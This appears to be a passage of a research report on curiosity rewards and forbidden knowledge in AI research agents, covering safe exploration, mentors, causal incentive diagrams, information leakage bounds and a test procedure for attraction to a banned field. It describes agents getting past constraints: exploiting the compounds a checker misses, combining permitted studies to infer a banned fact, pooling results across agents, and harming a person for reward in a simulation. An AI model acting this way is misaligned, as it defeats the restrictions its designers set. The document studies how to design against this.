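The zone may also grow fastest where designers least want it to. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a cart with a balancing pole and rewarded it for moving in one direction. The safe set expanded first in that direction and only later reached its full extent. If the most promising solvents lay close to class K, an agent of this kind would probably expand the zone toward class K first.

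### Paying the agent to find the boundary

Some methods go further and reward the agent for learning where the danger begins. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, consider an agent that may test only options it is confident are safe. Each time, it chooses the safe test x that tells it most about whether some other option z is safe:

maximise over x and z: I(result of testing x; whether z is safe)

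This is the mutual information from the coin example. If the agent thinks z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it has 1 bit to learn. Bottero and colleagues' formula gives how much of that bit the agent can expect to learn from each test. A noise-free test of a permitted compound whose safety has a 0.9 correlation with z's yields about 0.55 bits. At a correlation of 0.5, the test yields about 0.13 bits.

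If z is a class K compound and "safe" means "not poisonous", the agent will study the permitted compounds that most resemble z. It never enters the no-go area, but it is rewarded for working out which members of class K are poisonous, which is a large step towards X. A designer would want this for most physical dangers, since a robot that knows where the cliff edge is can work closer to it, but when the knowledge itself is forbidden, the reward encourages the agent to acquire it.

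The reward disappears if the agent doesn't have to discover the boundary. When the designers supply the full list of banned compounds, and "safe" means only "not on the list", the agent has no uncertainty about z and gains 0 bits from every test. The designers could therefore enforce the ban with a fixed limit that never changes with the agent's data, and use a separate, learned limit for ordinary laboratory dangers, such as explosions. The learned limit could expand only within the area the fixed one permits.

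The fixed limit could be a safety filter, a program that replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. Yang and colleagues criticise filters based on human-designed limits for confining agents to unreasonably small zones, but a zone that doesn't grow is an advantage when the purpose is to enforce a ban. A fixed limit is also easier to tighten. Bottero and colleagues' method never removes an option from the safe set, so designers who discovered a new hazard in class J couldn't withdraw permission.

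### The incentive behind the constraint

A constraint removes options without changing how much the agent would gain from them. In the earlier example, a week on class K was worth 2 units more than a week on class J. An agent with d = 0 works on J, but it would still gain 2 more units from K. If the designers allow up to a 5% chance of entering K, an agent that maximises reward will use the full 5%, for an average gain of 0.1 units. As J becomes familiar, the constraint has to counter a stronger incentive to enter K.

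The outcome then depends on how accurately the constraint identifies class K. Suppose the class has 1,000 members and the program that checks for it misses 1% of them. The agent can then choose among 10,000 permitted compounds and 10 forbidden ones that the program has passed by mistake. An agent with no preference for class K would pick one of those 10 about once in a thousand choices. But if they bring the highest reward, an agent that can tell will pick them first, and the program will fail almost at once even though it catches 99% of the class.

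A constraint is therefore much safer when the agent has little to gain by getting past it. Designers should use one even if they have cancelled the curiosity reward for class K, because an indifferent agent can still do what is banned. But they should still correct the reward when a constraint is in place.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues take a different approach with Mentee, the agent they designed after proving that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Mentee never explores by itself. At each step, it either takes the action it expects to bring the most reward or lets a mentor, who could be a person, choose for it. The probability that the mentor chooses is

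Σ over m, Σ over k from 0 to m − 1, of [1 / (m²(m + 1))] · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)}

Here m is the length of a stretch of mentoring, and V(m, k) is the information the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from such a stretch. The constant η sets how readily the agent defers to the mentor. Counting recent estimates as well as the current one helps keep the mentor in charge long enough to finish a longer stretch.

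The weights add up to 1, so if η is 0.1 and the agent expects 2 bits per step from stretches of every length, it defers to the mentor 20% of the time. If it expects 0.1 bits per step, it defers 1% of the time. Expected information gain determines how often the mentor acts, but it isn't a reward, so Mentee has no curiosity-based reason to enter class K.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, Mentee's expected reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero because it has only a finite amount to learn. The proof requires that Mentee's initial beliefs give some probability to the true world and to the mentor's actual behavior, and that Mentee doesn't look ever further ahead as time passes.

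They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid that contained walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave 1 unit of reward three times out of four, while a trap took away 30 units at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

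### A mentor who never enters the no-go area

Suppose the chemist never touches class K. Mentee learns this from the chemist's choices and then expects mentoring to provide no direct information about the class. Its ignorance of class K therefore stops affecting how often it defers, however long the ban lasts.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that when acting by itself it could still do something disastrous in pursuit of reward because it has generalised badly. It may also have no reason of its own to stay out of a no-go area. In the grid, Mentee initially gave every square a one in four chance of being a trap, so it had a strong reason to avoid unknown squares. The solvent agent has no such deterrent from entering class K. Because Mentee plans for reward, learning X would still be worth 1.5 units to it in the earlier choice between two projects,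 and it might run the forbidden test itself.

Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier agent, designed by Vanessa Kosoy, that closes this gap by taking an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor never enters class K, neither will the agent. But the rule works only in a world with a limited number of states the agent can recognise. A research agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so its designers would have to decide which situations count as the same.

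A mentor could also veto the agent's actions instead of choosing them. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. Their own design suits dangers that a mentor avoids out of habit, without knowing they are dangerous. A chemist can easily recognise a class K compound, so a veto seems better for enforcing a situation ban. It would help much less with a fact ban, because the chemist would have to notice that a harmless-looking experiment on class J was revealing X.

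Relying on a mentor may also reduce performance. If the chemist's own approach would earn 4 units a week and the best permitted research would earn 7, Mentee is guaranteed only 4. It may do better by using what the chemist has shown it more consistently, as it did in the grid. But if the chemist never tries an unusual, permitted kind of synthesis, Mentee may never learn that it works. Choosing a more adventurous chemist would recover some of that loss, as long as the chemist still avoided class K.

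## Paying only for permitted information

Designers can name the facts the agent may learn and reward it only for learning those, instead of restricting what it may do, as budgets and mentors do. Let X be the forbidden fact about class K, as before, and let Y be a permitted fact. The reward program measures how much each observation changes the agent's beliefs about Y and ignores any change in its beliefs about X.

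The agent then gets no reward for learning restricted trivia, such as the year chemists first made class K. But it still has a reason to learn X wherever X helps it predict Y. Suppose Y is whether a new class J compound is poisonous, which depends on whether it contains X. X might be any of eight structural features, and the compound has four of them, so the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. A permitted assay that is right nine times in ten would provide 0.53 bits of information about Y, while a forbidden experiment that identified X would provide the full bit. At β = 0.5, the agent would give up about 0.23 units of task reward to run the forbidden experiment instead of the assay.

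In general, learning X earns the agent I(X;Y) bits on average. That amount is zero only when the two facts are unrelated.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Calculating I(X;Y) takes probabilities that designers may not have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows that a causal influence diagram is enough to find out whether X could be worth knowing. The diagram shows a decision, a reward and the facts that bear on them, with arrows for what influences what.

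To fit this form, a reward for information has to become a reward for a decision. The agent can state a probability for each possible answer to Y and lose −log₂ q units, where q is the probability it gave to the true answer. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) explains that, under this rule, an observation reduces the average loss by exactly its mutual information with Y. For the assay, this reduction is 0.53 bits.

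Let M be the assay's result, D the agent's forecast and U its payment. The diagram is:

```
X → Y → M → D → U
Y → U
```

The test has three steps:

1. Add an arrow from X to D, as if the agent could see X before making its forecast.
2. Mark D and everything else the agent sees, which here is only M.
3. Look for an open path between X and U that doesn't use the new arrow. A marked fact blocks any path that runs through it, with one exception. Where two arrows on the path point into the same fact, the path is open only if the agent sees that fact or something it influences.

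No node on the path X → Y → U is marked, so X could be worth knowing. Whether it is depends on what the agent observes.

| What the agent sees before its forecast | Open path from X to U | Could X be worth knowing? |
|---|---|---|
| The assay's result | X → Y → U | yes |
| Y itself | none, because Y is marked | no |
| The assay's result, when X has no influence on Y | none | no |
| A reading R from a contaminated sample, when X has no influence on Y | X → R ← Y → U | yes |

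In the last row, if a class J sample contains traces of class K, the reading depends on both. An agent that knew X could subtract the contaminant's effect, so it would have a reason to learn X even though X has nothing to do with the question. Cleaner samples would remove that reason without changing the reward.

Giving the agent the answer to Y also makes X useless for that question. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes an app that recommends how much to eat and uses a step count to judge how active someone is. Once the app has the step count, an estimate of walking distance based only on the steps adds no information. In the same way, an agent that knew whether the class J compound was poisonous would earn nothing more on that question by identifying X. The answer would reveal 1 of the 3 bits about X.

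Hiding related data can have the opposite effect. In an example from the 2021 paper, a university predicts applicants' grades. The paper's diagram has race influencing which school a student attends, and the school influencing grades. If the predictor's inputs include the school, knowing a student's race would add nothing. If the university hides the school, the path from race to grades is open under the test, so race becomes worth knowing. Withholding data on class J could likewise make X more valuable to the solvent agent.

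A blocked path guarantees that X has no value for the decision, but an open path shows only that X has value under some set of probabilities. The test covers a single decision, so designers have to treat the agent's whole research plan as one choice. It also can't detect an influence that is missing from the diagram. If task reward replaces U, the same test identifies the interest in X that Good's theorem predicts for an agent with no curiosity.

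### The least an experiment can reveal

The agent can also learn about X without any incentive to. In the example, Y depends only on X, so the 0.53 bits that the permitted assay gives about Y are also 0.53 bits about X. When Y depends on other things too, the assay can reveal less about X.

Makhdoumi and colleagues study how someone can share data with an analyst but keep a related fact private. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who shares film ratings to get recommendations but doesn't want to reveal their politics. The person shares a distorted version of the ratings. The privacy funnel is the problem of finding the distortion that reveals as little as possible about the private fact while still giving the analyst a required amount of information about the ratings.

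For a laboratory, the designers choose an instrument, and the agent takes the analyst's place. If O is the instrument's reading and t is the number of bits the agent needs to learn about Y, the problem becomes:

minimise I(X;O) subject to I(Y;O) ≥ t

These papers are about releasing data, and none of them applies its results to exploration. The mathematics carries over if the instrument responds only to Y. An instrument that also picks up X directly could leak more than the results below allow. The designers also need to know how X and Y are related, and they should calculate the leakage using the agent's existing beliefs, which may differ from their own.

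*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) shows that an instrument providing t bits of information about Y must leak at least t − H(Y|X) bits about X, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that would remain if X were known. Suppose the agent has 3 bits of uncertainty about Y and would have 1 bit left if it knew X. An instrument that provides 2.5 bits about Y must then leak at least 1.5 bits about X. An instrument that reads Y perfectly five times in six and otherwise shows nothing also provides 2.5 bits about Y, and it leaks 1.67 bits about X. The minimum possible leakage is therefore between 1.5 and 1.67 bits.

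Makhdoumi and colleagues also suggest a practical method. It starts with the full set of readings and repeatedly merges the pair whose merger most reduces the leakage, as long as the readings still reveal enough about Y. Because it chooses one merger at a time, it may miss the best overall solution.

Keeping a leak small limits how much it can improve anyone's guesses about X. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that if the loss from a guess always lies between −L and L, a leak of I nats lowers the average loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I. With L = 1, a leak of 0.01 nats can lower it by up to 0.28. Because this limit shrinks only with the square root of the leak, the designers would have to reduce the leak a hundredfold to reduce the limit tenfold.

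### When both facts are quantities

Suppose X is now the potency of a class K compound and Y is the potency of its class J neighbour. If both follow bell curves with correlation ρ, and the instrument adds Gaussian noise to Y, *Bottleneck Problems* gives the leakage exactly. In bits, it is

½ log₂ [1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − 2^(−2t)))]

For t = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the term in round brackets that contains t is 0.75, so the leakage is ½ log₂ (1/0.8125), or about 0.15 bits.

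| Learned about Y (bits) | Leaked about X at ρ = 0.5 | Leaked about X at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.03 |
| No limit | 0.21 | 1.20 |

Most of the leakage comes early. At ρ = 0.5, the first bit an agent learns about Y gives it more than two thirds of everything Y can reveal about X. Blurring the instrument therefore helps only if the designers blur it heavily.

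They can also start from an allowance for X and calculate how much the agent may learn about Y. Under the corresponding formula in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015), an agent allowed 0.05 bits about X may learn 0.22 bits about Y at ρ = 0.5, but only 0.06 bits at ρ = 0.9. A strict fact ban would stop nearly all useful work on compounds that closely resemble class K.

Gaussian noise isn't the best way to limit leakage, however. An instrument that measured Y to 10 bits of precision but worked only one time in ten would also provide 1 bit on average, and at ρ = 0.5 it would leak an average of 0.02 bits about X instead of 0.15. This advantage is partly an artefact of counting bits, since most of the 10 bits are extra decimal places that may be useless to a chemist. Whenever the instrument did work, the agent would also learn 0.21 bits about X at once.

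### When nothing need leak

Ideally, the agent would learn something about Y and nothing about X, which the literature calls perfect privacy. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, prove that this is impossible for two correlated Gaussian quantities if the instrument sees only Y. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, prove the same for any two related yes-or-no facts. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* shows that if two such facts are each equally likely to be yes or no and agree nine times in ten, any such instrument reveals at least 0.53 bits about X for every bit it reveals about Y.

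Perfect privacy is possible when Y has more possible results than X, and sometimes when it doesn't. Suppose X is one of two equally likely candidates. A stain applied to a class J compound stays colourless half the time, whichever candidate is right. Otherwise it turns red for one candidate and blue for the other. A colour photograph of the stain provides 1.5 bits about Y and leaks 0.5 bits about X. A black-and-white photograph in which red and blue look the same still shows whether the stain changed colour, which provides 1 bit about Y and leaks nothing about X.

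A subtler instrument can give readings that tell the agent something about Y but nothing about X. In Rassouli and Gündüz's main example, X has two values and Y has four possible results. Before the experiment, the probability that X has its first value is 46.25%. Result 1 would lower this to 30%, and result 2 would raise it to 80%. One of the instrument's readings means that the result was 1 with a probability of 67.5% and 2 with a probability of 32.5%. An agent that sees this reading calculates 0.675 × 30% + 0.325 × 80% = 46.25%, so it learns nothing about X. The other readings also leave the probability at 46.25%. The agent learns roughly 0.9 of the 1.75 bits in Y, but the designers must know exactly how each result bears on X, because an error in those figures would let the agent learn something about X from the readings.

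Rassouli and Gündüz also show that perfect privacy is possible for Gaussian quantities if the instrument has access to X. For instance, a trusted machine that knew the class K potency could subtract the part of Y that X predicts and show the agent only the rest. The agent would learn 1 bit about Y at ρ = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at ρ = 0.9, and nothing about X. But the laboratory would have to store X inside the machine, and an agent that later saw the unadjusted reading could work out X by comparing it with the adjusted one.

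A leak-free instrument can reveal at most H(Y|X) bits, the part of Y that X doesn't explain. Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, showed when an instrument whose only input is Y can reach this maximum. Any result that can occur under two values of X must have the same probability under both. The stain meets this condition, since a colourless result has a probability of 50% for either candidate, and the black-and-white photograph reaches the maximum of 1 bit. Rassouli and Gündüz's example doesn't meet it, and its 0.9 bits are well below the maximum of 1.62.

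The condition is also sufficient when X or Y has only two values, but it may not be when each has three. Coban and colleagues describe a case in which each value of X allows two of the three values of Y, with equal probability. The condition holds, yet by Rassouli and Gündüz's test no leak-free instrument could reveal anything about Y.

Coban and colleagues prove that checking whether the maximum is attainable is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The running time of their own method doubles with each additional value of X. It is practical for the eight candidates in the solvent example, but forty candidates would take about four billion times as long. For a real laboratory, estimating the probabilities would probably be much harder than the computation.

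Information about Y also isn't always useful. Calmon and colleagues prove that leakage can become very small relative to what the agent learns when there are many independent pairs of permitted and secret facts. Suppose each of five compounds has a permitted yes-or-no fact and a secret one, and the two agree 75% of the time. Reading one permitted fact provides 1 bit about Y and leaks 0.19 bits about the secrets. An instrument that reports only whether the number of permitted "yes" answers is odd also provides 1 bit and leaks less than 0.001 bits, but chemists seldom need that information.

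### Harmless alone, revealing together

Each of these limits applies to a single experiment, but a research agent runs many and remembers the results. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and let X be A xor B, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| A | B | X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that learns only coin A or only coin B still gives X even odds, but an agent that learns both knows X for certain. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* (Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz, 2019) uses this property to protect people's privacy, because publishing X gives information about the pair of coins without revealing either one. A fact ban has the reverse problem, because the individual facts are permitted but their combination is forbidden.

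For the solvent agent, A might be whether potency rises with molecular size in class J, and B whether it does in class L. If the trends match, the dangerous feature in class K is a ring, and if they differ, it is a side chain. A reviewer who checked each study separately would correctly find zero leakage in each. The agent would be rewarded with 2 bits for learning two permitted facts, and would then also know the forbidden one.

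Checking pairs of studies would catch this case but not the same trick with three coins. Among 100 studies there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and with ten coins any nine reveal nothing. The designers can avoid checking every combination by keeping a ledger of what the agent already knows and measuring what each new study would add to it:

I(X; A, B) = I(X; A) + I(X; B | A) = 0 + 1

The first study adds nothing to the agent's knowledge of X and the second adds a full bit, so the ledger would block the second. It would have allowed the class L study if the agent had asked for it first. The ledger must include what the agent learned in training and anything it can get from other agents. Otherwise, two agents with separate ledgers could each learn the result of one coin and share their results to work out X.

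Small leaks also accumulate. At ρ = 0.5, measuring the same class J compound repeatedly can reveal at most 0.21 bits about X. But if the agent learns 1 bit about each of ten different compounds whose measurements are related only through X, the total leakage is 0.86 bits. With a hundred compounds, it is 2.3 bits. An allowance for X therefore has to cover the whole project.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had not learned X

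Coarse instruments and a ledger limit what the agent learns, but X would still be useful to it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a reward that could remove the incentive to learn X. They define delicate state as a part of the world that an agent could easily harm by influencing it deliberately and for which nobody can write down a good reward. Their agent earns reward only for effects of its actions that don't run through delicate state.

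In one simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 unit of reward and the short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead compute the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

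The calculation has three steps:

1. The designers identify the delicate state and draw the paths by which it influences the reward.
2. The program predicts how that state would develop without the agent's influence. It can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the state usually changes, or assume that the state stays as it is.
3. The program computes the reward with the predicted state in place of the real one.

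The designers could protect X by treating the agent's own beliefs about X as the delicate state, though Farquhar and colleagues don't consider this use. In the earlier choice between two projects, learning X raised the agent's average reward from 4 units to 5.5, because the agent could switch to the risky project when that project was sure to succeed. A path-specific reward for the decision to investigate X would be calculated as if the agent still considered all eight candidates equally likely when it chose a project. The agent would then choose the conventional project and receive 4 units whether or not it investigated X.

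This goes further than changing the curiosity reward, because it also removes instrumental interest. It would also remove the incentive to detour through class K, since the program would pay for later permitted work as if the agent had never learned the restricted technique. An agent that spent a week on class K would still lose a week of paid work elsewhere.

### What the method needs to know

The program has to work out what the agent would have done, and what reward it would have received, if it had never learned X. That is easy with two projects and a short list of candidates. For an agent built on a language model, it might require running a second copy that has seen no evidence about X on the same tasks in a simulator. If the copy could read the first agent's notes, it might learn X from them and the incentive would return.

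Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't measure effects spanning more than one step without further assumptions, such as those a simulator makes possible. An inaccurate prediction of the delicate state makes the reward a poorer guide to the task, but it doesn't bring the incentive back as long as the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent does. An error in the diagram is more serious. If the agent's knowledge of X also improved its choice of assays, and the diagram omitted that path, the agent would still be rewarded for learning X.

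### Learning X by accident

Removing the incentive doesn't stop the agent from influencing the delicate state as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They tested this with a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Path-specific rewards slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the system chose articles at random.

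The agent may also exploit an accident. If the person in the ice-cream simulation ends up in the river through a random error, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, once the solvent agent knew X, it would earn a real 10 units by choosing the risky project when that was sure to succeed, and its path-specific reward for that choice would include them. Farquhar and colleagues consider such flexibility desirable in many cases, but it is less desirable with forbidden knowledge, which the agent can't easily unlearn.

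Whether knowledge of X is stable depends on how closely X is tied to permitted work. An agent that studies paint pigments is unlikely to discover the lethal feature of class K by accident. In the two-coin example, an agent with a path-specific reward would still run both studies and end up knowing X, because each study earns 1 bit for a permitted fact. The designers would still need the ledger to block the second study.

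## Testing whether an agent is still drawn to the restricted field

Each of these remedies depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real agent, so designers need to measure what the finished agent does. No published experiment appears to have tested a curiosity reward in an agent that has been told a topic is off-limits, so the procedure below combines methods that researchers have used for other purposes.

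The closest template comes from AI welfare research. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three of Anthropic's Claude models move between four rooms in a virtual environment. Each room held 20 letters on one theme: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The researchers compared the rooms each model chose with its stated preferences and found reliable correlations in some models and conditions. They didn't forbid any room or use a curiosity reward.

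### A procedure with harmless topics

Designers shouldn't run the first test on class K, because an agent that failed would learn the forbidden fact. They can instead invent two families of dyes, P and Q, and use a program to set their properties at random. The agent can't have read the answers during training, and finding them would harm nobody.

1. Give P and Q the same number of dyes, equally difficult hidden rules and the same task reward. Run the reward program on both to confirm that a first visit earns the same curiosity reward.
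2. Let the agent choose between them with no ban, and adjust the fields if it clearly prefers one.
3. Declare one field off limits but leave it unlocked. Pick the field at random for each run.
4. Ask the agent to sort sample experiments into permitted and forbidden ones, to check that it understood the ban.
5. Record the share of visits that go to the restricted field.
6. Raise the task reward in one field until the agent chooses both equally often. The extra reward is the price it will pay to enter the restricted field or to stay out.
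7. Lock the restricted field and let a fresh copy of the agent work on the permitted one. Then ask it held-out questions about the restricted facts, meaning questions it never saw while it worked.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 with an agent trained without the curiosity reward, and again as the agents use up the permitted field.

Swapping the label in step 3 cancels out the effect of habits that have nothing to do with the ban. Suppose the agent picks P 70% of the time because P comes first in a menu. If P is the restricted field in half the runs and Q in the other half, the restricted field's average share is (70% + 30%)/2 = 50%. Tagliabue and Dung took a similar precaution by assigning the themes to rooms at random in each session.

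They also tested whether a model kept its preference when acting on it cost coins. After a model had read four letters, they gave it 200 coins and charged 20 to enter the room with its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In another condition, they paid the model to enter, with 2 coins for the favourite topics and 20 for criticism. Fixed amounts like these show whether a preference outweighs a particular sum, but not how strong it is. To measure its strength, designers have to vary the amount. If the agent chooses the restricted field 80% of the time when the permitted field gives 0.5 units more reward, 50% at 1 unit and 20% at 1.5, its preference for the restricted field is worth 1 unit of reward.

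The locked runs in step 7 can also reveal attraction, because the agent may keep trying to access the restricted field. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (2025), a robotics paper, compared eight versions of an exploration reward in 100 simulations each, and recorded how much of the map the agent covered and how often a safety filter overrode its actions. Designers of a research agent could count blocked attempts in the same way.

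The designers need a baseline for the held-out questions. With 100 four-option questions, a copy of the agent that has done no experiments should score about 25. If the agent scores 40 after working only on the permitted field, information has leaked. The designers should also plant a leak, for example by making one property of Q follow from two properties of P. If the questions don't detect the planted leak, a low score elsewhere doesn't show that no information leaked.

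### Reading the results

| Finding | Share of visits to the restricted field | Reward given up | Score after locked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | above 50% | some, to enter | at the baseline |
| Indifference | about 50% | none | at the baseline |
| Avoidance | below 50% | some, to stay out | at the baseline |
| Leakage | any | any | above the baseline |

Leakage can occur together with any of the other three, even complete avoidance.

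An indifferent agent should make half its visits to the forbidden field when only a declaration keeps it out, which is why the real field also needs a lock. But a language model trained to follow instructions will probably obey the ban and hardly ever enter, which counts as avoidance in the table. The comparison in step 8 shows what the curiosity reward contributes. Suppose the agent trained without it gives up as much as 4 units to stay out, and the agent trained with it gives up only 3. Neither enters at equal payoffs, so both have a zero share of visits. The curiosity reward still adds 1 unit of attraction, so it fails the test for reward-level indifference.

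Because P and Q are equally useful, the basic test can't detect instrumental interest. To test for overall indifference, the designers have to make the restricted field more useful, for instance by hiding a technique there that triples the rate of permitted discoveries.

Even an agent with an unrepaired curiosity reward would pass the basic test on the first day, because both fields start out equally novel. The table shows how much reward the agent would give up to enter the restricted field once, under a count bonus of 1/√n and considering only that visit. The restricted field's count stays at 1. A negative value means that the agent would give up reward to stay out.

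| Visits to the permitted field | No repair | Restricted bonus masked to zero | Restricted bonus kept equal to the permitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | +0.99 | −0.01 | 0 |

The unrepaired reward looks perfect on the first day but causes strong attraction after 10,000 visits. The mask causes strong avoidance at first and looks almost perfect by the later stage. Designers therefore need to test at several stages and include an agent with an unrepaired reward as a check. If the test doesn't find attraction in that agent at the later stages, it isn't sensitive enough to rule out attraction in other agents.

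### How many choices the test needs

Small preferences are hard to distinguish from chance. To tell a 55% share from 50%, the designers need about 780 independent choices, which gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real preference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. A 60% share takes about 190 choices, and a 70% share about 47.

Tagliabue and Dung ran ten sessions for each model in each condition, which is enough to detect only strong preferences. If each session gave a single choice between two fields, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 would pass the same 5% test. An agent with a 55% chance of choosing one field in each session would produce such a split about 3% of the time.

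The choices also have to be independent. Entering the restricted field once changes what the agent knows and its novelty bonus, so 780 choices within one run don't count as 780 observations. The designers can save the agent at a chosen stage and offer the choice once to each of many copies. They should do this for several separately trained agents, because copies of one agent share its quirks.

A result close to 50% doesn't prove indifference. With 780 choices, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true share could be 53% even if the observed share is exactly 50%. The designers should decide in advance how large a preference they could tolerate. They should probably express it as how much the agent would give up for access to the restricted field, since a small preference on each visit can add up over a long project.

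### A grid world with lava

The closest experiment with curiosity rewards concerns physical danger. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, placed agents in a small grid world with walls, slippery ice and lava. Touching lava ended the episode. The agent started in a corner and had to get past a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the world. It could then cross the ice to reach a larger area, or take a longer but more predictable route.

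The researchers compared novelty, information gain and empowerment as rewards, with no task reward. Their simpler agent kept a table of what followed each action in each position, and they ran it for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. The information-gain agent discovered the most positions, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict where it would slide, and it slid into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the world and discovered more positions per death than the others. The paper plots the deaths but doesn't give totals in the text.

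The second agent learned its own internal picture of the world from images over a million steps. Empowerment led it to explore the first room but not beyond the bottleneck, and combining rewards gave a smaller advantage. The novelty agent explored poorly in further tests because small changes in its internal picture kept making familiar places look new.

These results show that the choice of curiosity reward affects how often an agent runs into danger, but they don't measure whether a ban attracts it. An agent that enters lava loses all the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode, whereas declaring a field restricted takes no reward away. The information-gain agent was also drawn to the ice rather than the lava. The RND agent that kept jumping over a skull isn't evidence of attraction to a ban either, because the skull was a danger in its game and nothing had instructed the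 agent to stay away.

The study suggests two additions to the dye test. The designers should record whether the agent entered by choice or by accident, since repairing the reward won't prevent accidents. They should also measure how much permitted work the agent does, because the empowerment agent that never left its starting position would look perfectly obedient if they counted only visits.

### Are language-model agents curious at all?

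If an agent has no curiosity, its lack of interest in a restricted field is not evidence about the repair. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest behavioural tests for curiosity, besides checking whether the agent prefers informative actions. In one, the agent predicts the result of each action and the tester scores the prediction. In another, the agent's errors on new cases have to fall more than those of a control agent that hasn't seen the same results. In a third, the tester clears the agent's working text but keeps its stored memory. The agent's predictions should remain accurate, then get worse when the tester wipes the memory too.

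The last test would also help with leakage. Designers could ask the held-out questions after each kind of reset to find out whether restricted knowledge is stored in a memory they can delete.

Amayuelas and colleagues think that few current language-model agents would meet their standard. They name three systems, including AutoDiscovery and WorldLLM, in which the agent's next action depends on what it expects to learn. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its surroundings and acts where its predictions are poor. Systems like these would be the most informative to test first.

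*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) provides direct evidence that ordinary agents often ignore what they find. The researchers planted the complete solution to each task in the agent's workspace, then recorded how often the agent saw that the solution was there and how often it opened or used it.

| Type of task | Saw the solution | Opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
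| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The agents weren't avoiding a suspected trap. Another model read their written reasoning and found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. The agents were also able to use the solution, since they did much better when the researchers put it in their instructions.

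An agent may rarely visit the restricted field because it doesn't notice the opportunity to enter. The designers should record separately whether it noticed an opportunity and whether it took it. If it notices in 80% of runs and enters in 40%, it takes half the opportunities it notices. They should also report how often at least one of several attempts leads to entry, because a single entry can be enough to learn a fact. In the AppWorld tasks, one model used the planted solution in 6.3% of single attempts, but in sets of ten attempts, at least one used it 41.5% of the time.

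An agent's inattention is an unreliable safeguard. Engländer and colleagues tested models older than the best of late 2026, and small changes in setup made a large difference. On the command-line tasks, one model used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Limiting agents to a plain command line, without a special editing tool, roughly doubled how often they used what they found. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to be more curious, and none worked.

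### How research agents explore

Longer research projects show similar weaknesses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. They spent less than half their budget. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

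An agent that settles on a direction this early may never consider the restricted field, whatever its reward. A test with 780 separate projects on that budget could cost up to $2.3 million, so saved copies and simulated laboratories are the only practical way to collect enough choices.

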